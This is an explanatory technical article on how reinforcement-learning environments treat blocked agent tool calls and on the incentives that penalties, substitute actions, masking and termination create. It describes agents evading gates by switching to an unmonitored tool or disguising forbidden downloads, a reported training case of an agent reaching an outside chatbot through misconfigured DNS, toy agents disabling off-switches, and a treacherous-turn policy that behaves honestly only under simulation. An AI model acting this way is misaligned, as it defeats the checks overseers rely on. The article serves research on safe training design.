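# Blocked Tool Calls in Agent Training: Penalties, Substitute Actions, Omission, Termination and Error Messages

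## What happens when a training environment blocks a tool call

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training system makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. An agent may request something it isn't allowed to have, such as an internet connection or a file outside its working directory. A gate, which checks each tool call before it runs, can refuse the request. The training system must then handle the blocked call, an action that the agent chose but that never took place. It can carry out a different action, subtract reward, end the attempt, leave the call out of the record, or report the refusal and let the agent continue. The agent learns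 different things from each of these treatments, and some may lead it to make the blocked call more often.

Training environments now routinely refuse tool calls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names sandboxed environments as the means of containing models during research. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the sandboxes restrict the files, tools and network that a model can reach, and frontier training runs without an internet connection. Attempts have also become long, and Lambert notes in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that a single attempt in the training of Kimi K3, a July 2026 model, can span thousands of tool calls. Even if a gate refuses only one call in a thousand, most attempts of that length will include a refusal.

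### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes reinforcement learning as a series of steps. At each step, an agent observes its environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the current state is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. It chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

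Wolfe's *Agentic RL* defines the situation, or state, as the visible text together with the external environment, because a tool call can alter files or databases that the model does not currently see. An "action" can be a single token or a string of tokens, such as a tool call. Many implementations treat an entire completion as one action, according to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both tokens and tool calls matter when a call is blocked, since the gate allows or blocks the whole call and the training update changes the probabilities of tokens.

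An episode is one run of the task from start to end. People who train language models usually call it a rollout and, according to NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, use that word interchangeably with trajectory, the ordered record of states, actions and rewards. Rewards can arrive at any step, but much of the work on agents relies on an outcome reward, a single number given at the end of the rollout for success or failure.

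### One call, from writing to update

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a small program, and tests check whether the fix works. The agent reads the code, concludes that it needs a library, and writes a tool call consisting of the shell tool's name followed by a command to download the library from the internet. The model has only produced text at this point, and the command has not run yet. According to Wolfe, a marker at the end of the call stops generation so that the surrounding software can parse the request. Lambert calls this software the harness, which includes the loop that executes tools, the permissions and the sandbox.

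The gate acts between parsing and execution. If the gate allows the command, the harness runs it in an isolated copy of the environment used only for this rollout and appends the output to the text, and the model continues writing. If the gate refuses, the executed action (nothing, or whatever the training system substitutes) differs from the proposed action (the download). Usually the agent then continues until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. The harness then runs the tests and assigns a reward, such as 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

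Then comes the update. Its core is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ A · ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the average reward that the policy π earns, θ stands for the model's weights, aₜ is the token that the agent wrote at step t, and sₜ is everything that came before it. E denotes an average over rollouts. The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage, A, scales this change by how good the token was, as Lambert roughly puts it, and reverses the change when A is negative. Working systems also limit the size of each update and correct for the rollouts having come from a slightly older version of the model. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives this fuller version for agents that act over many turns.

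Raw reward would be a poor choice for A because a success is much more informative on a task that the agent nearly always fails than on one it always solves. Training systems therefore subtract a baseline. Two popular methods calculate it from a group of rollouts on the same task. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which a textbook chapter from Manning presents alongside GRPO, compares each rollout with the mean of the others. In a group of G rollouts, leaving one out multiplies the plain difference from the group mean by G/(G − 1), so with eight rollouts every advantage grows by a seventh and none changes sign. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

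GRPO and RLOO both assign a single advantage to the whole rollout. The attempted download therefore gets the same advantage as the line of code that fixed the bug, whether or not it affected the result. This causes most of the difficulty with blocked calls. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a second network, the critic, estimates advantages token by token, so a blocked call can receive its own advantage. Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers moved from GRPO to PPO for long tasks, where rollouts on the same prompt yield different numbers of training pieces with very uneven lengths. GRPO remains the most common choice.

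The sum should include only the tokens the agent wrote. The rollout also contains tool outputs, and training on them would teach the model to predict the external system instead of using it. Trainers therefore multiply each token's loss by a loss mask, which is 1 where the agent wrote the token and 0 elsewhere. The model still reads the masked tokens. If the harness returns a "network unavailable" message, the agent's later tokens depend on that message, and those later tokens do count in the update.

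### Five decisions that a refusal forces

When the gate allows a call, the environment runs it, the agent reads the output, the episode continues, and the reward comes at the end. The training update covers the call but not the output. When the gate blocks a call, the environment's designers have to decide how to handle each of these things.

When an environment blocks a tool call, its designer must choose whether to execute nothing or another action instead. What the agent observes next is a separate choice, and it can be an explicit refusal, no response, or the other action's result with no sign of the substitution. The designer can leave the outcome reward alone or subtract something from it. The training update can include or exclude the blocked call's tokens, or the entire rollout. The episode can continue or stop.

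The main treatments differ mostly in which of these points they change.

| Treatment | Executed action | What the agent sees | Reward | Text in the update | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A safe action in place of the blocked one | The safe action's result, with or without a notice | Outcome reward | The rollout, with either the proposed or the substitute action on record | Continues |
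| Penalty | Usually nothing | Usually a refusal notice | Outcome reward minus a set amount | The rollout, blocked call included | Continues |
| Termination | Nothing | Nothing further | Whatever the designer assigns at that point; 0 if only success pays | The agent's text up to and including the call | Ends |
| Omission | Nothing | No response to the call, or a notice that the training data later leaves out | Outcome reward | All of the agent's text, all but the blocked call, or nothing from that rollout | Continues |
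| Error message | Nothing | A text that reports the refusal | Outcome reward | The agent's text, blocked call included; the mask covers the message | Continues |

Substitution has been used longest in safe reinforcement learning, where a shield that identifies the safe actions in each state can replace a blocked action with one of them. The other methods in the table are easier to apply to a coding agent, because an arbitrary command may have no safe equivalent.

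Because the decisions are separate, designers can combine the treatments. ToRL, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems by running code, returned error messages to the model, and its developers also tried a penalty for code that would not execute. Some treatments do not combine well. If a designer subtracts reward for a blocked call and also masks the call's tokens, the penalty lowers the advantage of everything else the agent wrote in that rollout but does not apply to the call itself. An error message at the end of a terminated episode has no effect on that episode, since the agent writes nothing after it.

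### Safety refusals, malformed calls and infrastructure failures

A harness can fail to carry out a tool call for three different reasons. A safety rule may forbid a call that is well formed and would have worked. The call may be malformed, with a missing tag, a wrong argument or code that does not run, leaving nothing to carry out. The infrastructure may also fail. Lambert lists inactive API keys, limits on processor time and bandwidth, and missing data that the model was told it had.

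Malformed calls, infrastructure failures and safety refusals can look alike to the agent. For example, a web server's "forbidden" reply may come from a firewall rule or an expired key. But the right lesson differs for each. After a malformed call, the agent should correct the call and make the same request again. After an infrastructure failure, it should learn nothing, because the call was fine and a penalty would discourage a good action for reasons outside the agent's control. After a safety refusal, it should give up that request and look for a permitted way to do the task. It should not keep rewriting the request until something gets through, as it would after a malformed call, because the safety gate exists to prevent that.

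An agent can have a strong incentive to make a blocked call. Lambert describes how the training of Nemotron, NVIDIA's model family, puts a firewall in front of GitHub so that software agents cannot read the reference solution to their task. This rule protects the reward more than anyone's safety, but as with a safety rule, an agent could increase its reward by making the forbidden call. 日本時事新聞 relays a case from OpenAI in which an agent working on a search task in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured name-lookup service (DNS), even though the training environment was supposed to have no internet connection. It adds that monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that staff stopped the job two and a half hours after their review began.

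Much of the evidence from language models concerns malformed calls, and it is mixed. Wang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the final reward whenever an agent's output broke the required format. On ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, this raised the success rate by 7.34 percentage points over the preceding configuration. In ToRL, according to Wolfe, a penalty of 0.5 for non-executable code did not help, and training on outcome rewards alone did as well or better. ToRL's developers suspected that the penalty made the model too cautious about writing code.

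Neither result settles how to treat a safety refusal. A badly formatted action never helps the agent, so a penalty for it reinforces the outcome reward. But a forbidden call may well appear in successful rollouts, where the outcome reward encourages the call and the penalty discourages it. In ToRL, caution also kept the model from making useful attempts at code, whereas a safety designer wants some reluctance to make forbidden calls, provided that it does not spread to permitted ones.

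Findings that depend on the arithmetic of the update, and not on the reason for the refusal, should carry over to forbidden calls. For example, Wang and colleagues found that GRPO learned the output format less reliably when the training system discarded groups in which every rollout had failed, because those groups had carried much of the signal about formatting. A penalty for forbidden calls would lose its signal in the same way if a filter removed the groups that contained it, though this is an inference that rests on a few assumptions. It is less safe to infer that an agent able to use an error message to fix its code would also use a refusal notice to find a permitted route, because it might look for a way around the restriction instead.

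### An example with eight rollouts

To compare the treatments, suppose eight rollouts attempt the same coding task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Four of them try to download a library, and the environment blocks the call. Three of these four later succeed by a permitted route, perhaps using a copy of the library already on disk, and the fourth fails. Two of the other four rollouts succeed. The group mean is therefore 5/8, or 0.625, so before any treatment changes the rewards, a successful rollout has an advantage of +0.375 and a failed one has an advantage of −0.625.

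The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Rollouts with the blocked call succeed 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest, although the call achieved nothing. The difference may arise because agents that try to use the right library have already understood the bug.

The net push on the blocked call is the sum of the advantages of the four rollouts that contain it. The update makes the call more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. While all eight rollouts stay in the group, their advantages add up to zero, so any push towards the rollouts with the call comes with an equal push away from those without it.

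Two simplifications keep the arithmetic short. The first is to skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is about 0.48 for these eight rewards. Dividing would roughly double every advantage without changing its sign. But a treatment that changes the rewards also changes the standard deviation, so the sizes of the net pushes under different treatments are only roughly comparable.

The second is to assume that the call contributes an equal gradient in each of the four rollouts. In practice, its wording and the text before it will vary, and its weight may vary too. Wang and colleagues point out that some systems average the loss within each sequence before averaging across sequences, which gives a token in a long sequence less influence than one in a short sequence. If each rollout is a single sequence, a blocked call has less influence when the agent recovers from the refusal and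 works for thirty more turns than when it gives up at once. These uneven weights can change the size of the net push and, when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, its sign.

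## How learning algorithms respond when the chosen action is not the one carried out

The sum of the advantages shows whether a single update makes a blocked call more or less likely, but the result of many updates depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms produce an agent that behaves as though the gate did not exist, and others produce an agent that plans around it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which algorithms produce each kind of agent. Their proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, and their experiments use toy environments, so applying the results to language models requires further argument.

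### A decision process with a gate in it

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. It assumes that the environment executes whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption. Their Modified-Action MDP has one extra component, the action-selection function

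P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Rewards and next states depend on the executed action.

Langlois and Everitt call the agent's policy π the virtual policy and the resulting distribution over executed actions the empirical policy. In a gated agent, the virtual policy proposes actions and the empirical policy describes which actions are carried out. A gate that permits only certain actions in each state could set the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scale up the probabilities of the permitted ones until they sum to one. The function that maps the virtual policy to the empirical one takes the whole policy as input, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act, perhaps by running it in simulation or interpreting its neural network's activations.

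### Four objectives and what they lead to

Learning algorithms differ in the condition a fully trained policy has to satisfy. In an ordinary MDP, the usual conditions all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that these conditions can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximization selects the policy with the highest expected total reward:

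π = arg max E [ Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ | π ]

Evolution strategies optimise this objective directly. They try random variations of a policy and move towards those that score higher, without modelling individual steps. The gate runs during the scored episodes, so the policy with the best expected score is by definition optimal for the gated environment (Proposition 1).

Q-learning works differently. It learns a Q-value for each state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows if the environment executes action a in state s and the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The Q-values must satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which s′ is the next state:

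Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E [ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value. This equation does not include the action-selection function, and its maximum covers every action in s′, including those the gate would refuse. The equation is therefore the same as for the ungated task and has the same solution, a policy that would be optimal if there were no gate (Proposition 2).

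Sarsa, another classic algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the current policy takes next. With a gate, that could mean either the action the policy chooses or the one carried out. Under the virtual policy value objective, the next action a′ is the one the virtual policy chooses, whether or not the gate would allow it. The action-selection function drops out again, and a policy that always picks the highest-valued action is optimal for the ungated task (Proposition 3).

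Under the empirical policy value objective, a′ is the action that the environment executes next. The Q-values are accurate for the gated environment because every action after the current step follows the empirical policy (Proposition 4). But the agent chooses its current action by comparing Q-values, and Q(s, a) is the value of a when the environment executes it. The agent therefore accounts for later blocks but not for a block on its current action.

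This combination can be inconsistent. Langlois and Everitt constructed a case in which no policy satisfies the objective. The gate intervenes only if the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. At any lower probability, that action has the highest value, above 2, but at probability 1 its value falls to −0.8, while another action has a value of 2.

### Two incentives

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid losing reward to a gate. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer towards states where the gate interferes less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid triggering the gate at the current step. For example, the agent might choose a permitted action, or its network might develop internal features that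 look harmless to an overseer.

| Objective | Example | Task for which the policy is suited | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | The gated task | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The ungated task | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The ungated task | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The gated task, except for a block at the current step | Yes | No |

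The policy's "adversarial" incentive to avoid triggering the gate can lead to compliance as well as evasion. A coding agent can avoid triggering the gate by giving up a forbidden download and using a copy of the library on disk, or by disguising the download as a command that the gate allows. A pure reward maximizer will prefer whichever earns more reward.

### A two-state example

Suppose a coding agent starts in a state where it can either open a shell, which a gate monitors, or run its code in a notebook tool, which the gate does not cover. Using the notebook earns 0.8 and ends the episode. Opening the shell earns 0 and leads to a second state with three actions, each of which ends the episode. Downloading the latest library earns 1, using an old local copy earns 0.5, and doing nothing earns 0. The gate replaces nine out of ten downloads with doing nothing, and rewards are not discounted.

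When Q-learning is updated on the executed actions, it assigns downloading a value of 1, based on the occasional download that succeeds. It therefore also assigns opening the shell a value of 1, compared with 0.8 for the notebook. The trained agent opens the shell and requests the download every time, which earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 on average. More training does not help, because each blocked attempt is recorded as "doing nothing" and so does not change the estimated value of a download.

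A reward maximizer compares what entire policies earn while the gate is running. Opening the shell and requesting the download earns 0.1, opening the shell and using the local copy earns 0.5, and using the notebook earns 0.8. The agent therefore learns to evade the gate by using the notebook, where the gate cannot stop it. If the notebook earned only 0.3, the same objective would lead the agent to comply by opening the shell and using the local copy, as a safety designer would want.

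Empirical Sarsa would choose the notebook even if the notebook were worth 0.3. In the shell, it would still request the download, since a download that goes through is worth more than anything else there. That choice earns 0.1, so one step earlier the algorithm values the shell at 0.1 and never gets the 0.5 from the local copy.

### Experiments in toy environments

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in the Simulation-Oversight environment. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, but one time in ten the environment puts it in the other setting. The agent can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real, while exploitation earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs the simulation to see what the agent would have done there.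 If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw in both settings. The supervisor kept catching them, and their average reward was close to −3. Both had earned about 2 at the start, when the way the code broke ties made them behave honestly. They discovered the exploit through random exploration. At the exploration rate used, the simulated agent did something other than the exploit about one time in fifteen, and the supervisor then let the real agent act.

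Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw in the reward there, earning a reward of 1. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, behaving honestly in simulation and exploiting the flaw outside it. However, it needed orders of magnitude more training data. Langlois and Everitt compare this policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent holds back so that a supervisor will let it proceed to a setting with higher stakes. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

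The other two tests used environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In Off-Switch, the agent walks to a goal through a corridor where, half of the time, an interruption holds it in place for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. In Whisky and Gold, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions after that are random, which makes it harder to reach the gold.

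Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button and avoided the whisky. The off-switch result for Virtual Sarsa is the least certain, because individual runs fluctuated between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Designers would want an agent to accept being switched off and to avoid damaging itself, but no algorithm did both.

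A designer can change this by choosing which action goes into the training record. If Q-learning is trained on the proposed action instead of the executed one, the agent learns to allow for the modification as part of how the environment responds. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions in their off-switch test, but they had to alter the code so that it learned from the executed action.

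### Why on-policy and off-policy do not predict the result

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the case where an operator temporarily takes control of an agent. Its example is a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, fetching boxes is worth at most 0.5, so it learns to stay inside.

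Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa's update uses the next action the agent actually takes, so interruptions lower its estimates of the states where they happen. A variant called Safe Sarsa instead updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which makes it safely interruptible.

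The proofs require interruptions that sometimes fail. If an operator always interrupts the agent in some situation, the agent may never learn what its other actions there are worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption rise towards 1 only gradually. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. But a gate in a training environment may block a forbidden call every time. The agent would then never execute the call, so the call's Q-value would stay at its initial value, and the proofs would not show whether the agent ends up proposing the call.

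Orseau and Armstrong linked their results to the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the best policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the policy it follows. Leike and colleagues adopted this explanation and listed policy-gradient methods among the on-policy algorithms that are not safely interruptible.

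Langlois and Everitt showed that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms does not predict the outcome. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but converges to the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, yet they behave differently from Virtual Sarsa and from each other. Safe Sarsa was already a counterexample, since it draws the next action the same way Virtual Sarsa does. The outcome depends on whether the gate's effects enter the algorithm's objective.

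Consistent with this account, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when Leike and colleagues let it learn from three steps of reward at a time, so they limited it to one. It probably learned this because rewards observed over several steps include the effects of the random actions that follow the whisky.

### Where language-model training falls

Policy-gradient training on whole-rollout rewards is closest to reward maximization under Langlois and Everitt's definitions. They did not study language models, so this is an inference, though it follows fairly directly from the mathematics.

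The training objective already accounts for a gate that runs during the rollouts, because the reward measures how well the task went with the gate in place. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as maximizing the expected reward of the whole response, and *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives the equivalent objective for agents that act over many turns. The update does not include a maximum over actions that the gate would have refused, or a value for a next action that the environment did not execute, which are the terms that make Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa fail to account for a gate.

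The gradient also remains correct. Let uₜ be the action that the agent proposes in state sₜ. The log-probability of a rollout τ is then

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log π_θ(uₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, gate(sₜ, uₜ))

Only the policy term depends on the weights θ, so the other terms vanish when differentiated. The ordinary update on the proposed action's tokens therefore follows the gradient of the reward the agent earns with the gate running. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, 2025) obtained a gradient of the same form for control tasks in which a safeguard replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They treated the safeguard as part of the environment and used the log-probability of the original action in the gradient.

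If this classification is right, a language-model agent is subject to both incentives. It can gain reward by no longer proposing blocked calls and by finding a tool that the gate does not cover. An experiment in a small environment offers some support. Leike and colleagues also trained A2C, a policy-gradient agent with a critic, in the off-switch environment, where it learned to press the button that disables the interruption.

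The argument fails if the gate's decision depends on the model's weights as well as on the proposed call. If a monitor reads the model's activations, for example, the final term of the equation also depends on θ, and the standard update ignores that dependence. Such dependence mattered in an experiment in Langlois and Everitt's appendix, where an agent chose between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment was more likely to execute an option the less probable the policy made it. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, divided its choices between the two better options and earned −0.54, slightly less than Q-learning's −0.46. REINFORCE therefore does not always maximize reward when something modifies its actions, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to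 future work. A gate that applies fixed rules to the text of each call does not create this problem.

The argument also assumes that the update includes the proposed call. If the training system masks that call or records a substitute in its place, the gradient has no term for the proposed call.

Outdated rollouts make the gradient less accurate. Zheng and colleagues explain that the usual token-level update only approximates the gradient of the whole-response reward. Each token has a ratio, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. An exact correction multiplies these ratios together, while the approximation starts at 1 and adds each ratio's deviation from 1. For a thousand tokens with a ratio of 1.001 each, the product is about 2.72, but the approximation gives 2. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon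 LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the approximate gradient matches the true one when the current model is the one that produced the rollouts. These errors make reward maximization less precise, but the gate still affects the reward.

Limited sampling is probably a bigger concern in practice. Langlois and Everitt's propositions describe policies that fully satisfy an objective, whereas real training stops earlier and reinforces only behaviour that the model happens to produce. An agent that never tries the notebook cannot learn that using it increases its reward. Small samples also distort the credit that a call receives. In the example with eight rollouts, the update makes the blocked call more likely because the call appears mostly in successful attempts. If the call makes no difference, attempts without it succeed just as often, so this error averages out over many rollouts from the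 same point, but eight are too few to rely on that.

### The price of ignoring the gate

An algorithm that ignores the gate does not teach the agent to avoid the blocked action, though it may look safer because it gives the agent no incentive to evade the gate. In the two-state example, the Q-learning agent requests the download in every episode, so if the developer removes the gate, the next request succeeds.

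Whether an agent should ignore interventions as it learns depends on what its reward favours. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but is absent after deployment. The car should not learn to rely on these corrections, so if its reward already favours staying on the road, it should learn as though nobody will intervene. When a gate blocks a forbidden download, however, the reward may favour the download. An agent that learns as though the gate did not exist is then safe only while the gate is running, so the developer must keep it in place after training.

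A reward maximizer may not stay safe without the gate either. If it has learned to use the local copy, it will probably keep using it at first after the gate is removed. But it learned this because downloads rarely led to reward under the gate, so further training without the gate could teach it to download again.

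## Carrying out a safe action in place of the blocked one

When a gate blocks an action, the environment can carry out a different one and let the episode continue. The designer has to choose the substitute and decide which of the two actions gets credit for what follows. The second decision is easy to overlook, but a poor choice can teach an agent to keep proposing an action that the environment has never executed.

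### The post-posed shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents one of the earliest versions with a formal guarantee. Its algorithm builds the shield before training from a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment or for some time after an event. The shield also forbids actions that are harmless now but could leave the agent unable to avoid a violation later. In one example, the level of a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Once open, the tank's valve has to stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres a second, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

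A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and corrects the choice afterwards. One step with a post-posed shield runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The shield checks the proposal against the safety rule.
3. If the proposal is safe, the shield passes it on. If not, the shield selects a safe action instead.
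4. The environment executes the action it receives, moves to the next state and returns a reward.
5. The agent receives the executed action and the reward, and updates its policy for that action.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options for what the agent should learn about a proposal that the shield replaced. The agent can assign the proposal a punishment, and so learn that it is unsafe without carrying it out. Or it can assign the proposal the same reward that the substitute earned, in which case unsafe proposals may well become part of the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action. The shield has to stay in place after training under both options, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe proposals.

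### Ranked proposals

If the agent proposes only one action and it is blocked, the shield must choose the replacement, but it has information only about which actions are safe, not which are useful. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses an action itself only if they are all unsafe. A ranking also lets the agent learn more from each step. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can make four updates, one for each proposed action and one for the action the shield executed.

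A language-model agent doesn't normally rank its tool calls, but a harness can get a similar effect by refusing a call and asking the model for another. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reports that a shield of this kind raised the success rate of a three-billion-parameter model from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. The model tended to escalate its permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked the escalation, the model asked for confirmation. A shield that immediately substituted a "halt" action would have ended the task instead. The experiment applied the shield to an existing model, so it shows that asking for a second proposal can help, but not what a model would learn from training on such episodes.

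### Why a fixed fallback rule preserves convergence

Many learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge on an ordinary Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another ordinary decision process. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out its transition probabilities. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the agent in effect faces

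T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if a is safe in s

T_φ(s, a, s′) = Σ π_r(ã | s) T(s, ã, s′) if the shield blocks a

The sum runs over the safe actions ã, and π_r(ã | s) is the probability that the fallback rule picks ã. The reward changes in the same way. A blocked proposal is then an ordinary action whose consequences are those of the fallback.

The proof requires π_r to stay the same over time, though it may depend on the state, the shield's memory and the agent's ranking. Suppose a blocked download at first leads to a no-op worth 0, and halfway through training the designer switches the fallback to a local copy worth 0.5. The value the agent has learned for proposing the download is now wrong. If the new rule stays fixed, the agent can relearn the value. But if a second model chooses the fallback and is still training, the value keeps changing and the proof doesn't apply.

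The argument can also fail when the shield has a memory that the agent cannot see. For example, a gate might allow network calls until the agent opens a confidential file and block them afterwards. An agent that has lost track of the file would find that the same call sometimes works and sometimes doesn't in what looks like the same state. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner observes the shield's state as well as the environment's, and relax this only for simple rules that need no memory. The proof also shows only that an algorithm keeps the guarantees it already has, so it is of little use for large neural networks trained with policy gradients, which generally lack them.

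An agent may keep proposing unsafe actions even after it converges. If the substitute is always the same safe action, proposing an unsafe action has the same result as proposing the substitute. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe actions unless the designer changes the reward. Another remedy is to choose the substitute at random from the safe actions. If three safe actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, an unsafe proposal is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent does better by proposing the action worth 1.

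Markgraf and colleagues describe a related problem in control tasks, which they call action aliasing. When a safeguard replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all earn the same reward, however close each was to being safe. A tool-using agent could have the same problem. If a gate replaced both a request for one forbidden file and a request for the whole disk with a no-op, the outcome reward would not teach the agent to prefer the smaller request.

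### Four ways to record a replaced action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning tuples for a step in which the shield may have changed the action. Below, a is the proposed action, ã is the executed action, s′ is the next state and r(s, ã) is the reward the environment returned.

| Record | Learning tuple | Action that the update credits |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | (s, a, s′, r(s, ã)) | Proposed |
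| Block penalty | (s, a, s′, r(s, ã) + r_penalty(s, a, ã)) | Proposed |
| Safe action | (s, ã, s′, r(s, ã)) | Executed |
| Both | The block-penalty tuple and the safe-action tuple | Each separately |

The next state and the reward are always the ones the environment actually returned. If the shield accepts the proposal, then ã equals a, the penalty is zero, and the four records are identical.

With the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, training always includes an update for the executed action, so punishing the blocked proposal as well produces the "both" record. Their other option gives the proposal the real reward. This combines the naive and safe-action tuples, which none of the four records does.

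The safe-action record seems the most accurate, because it pairs each action with its true consequences. It suits off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an example from control, in which the training system stores both the proposed and the executed action and trains the critic on the executed one. However, the policy is updated using the critic's estimates for the actions the policy proposes. When a proposed action is unsafe, the critic has to extrapolate, because no such action was ever executed. The method adds a penalty that steers the policy towards actions the filter will accept.

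### Crediting an action that the policy did not choose

On-policy algorithms such as PPO and GRPO assume that the recorded actions are samples from the policy under training, or from a slightly older version of it. The safe-action record breaks this assumption. Suppose that an agent in a shell proposes a download with probability 0.6, a local copy with probability 0.3 and doing nothing with probability 0.1, and that the gate replaces every download with doing nothing. The environment then does nothing 70 per cent of the time, although the policy chooses this only 10 per cent of the time. To use these samples as though the policy had chosen them, the update would have to multiply each by the importance ratio

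0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

PPO's ratio of current to older policy leaves out the gate, so at the first update it is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. That update gives "do nothing" seven times its proper weight. Clipping doesn't help, because it only acts on ratios that have moved away from 1. Using the correct ratio would only partly fix the problem, because the record contains no downloads.

The direction of the error depends on how the episode turns out. If doing nothing has a positive advantage, the agent learns to imitate the gate, which a designer might welcome. If it has a negative advantage, the update makes doing nothing less likely. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per action, the lost probability goes mainly to the download, because that is already the most likely action. A bad result from the gate's substitute then makes the agent more likely to propose the forbidden download.

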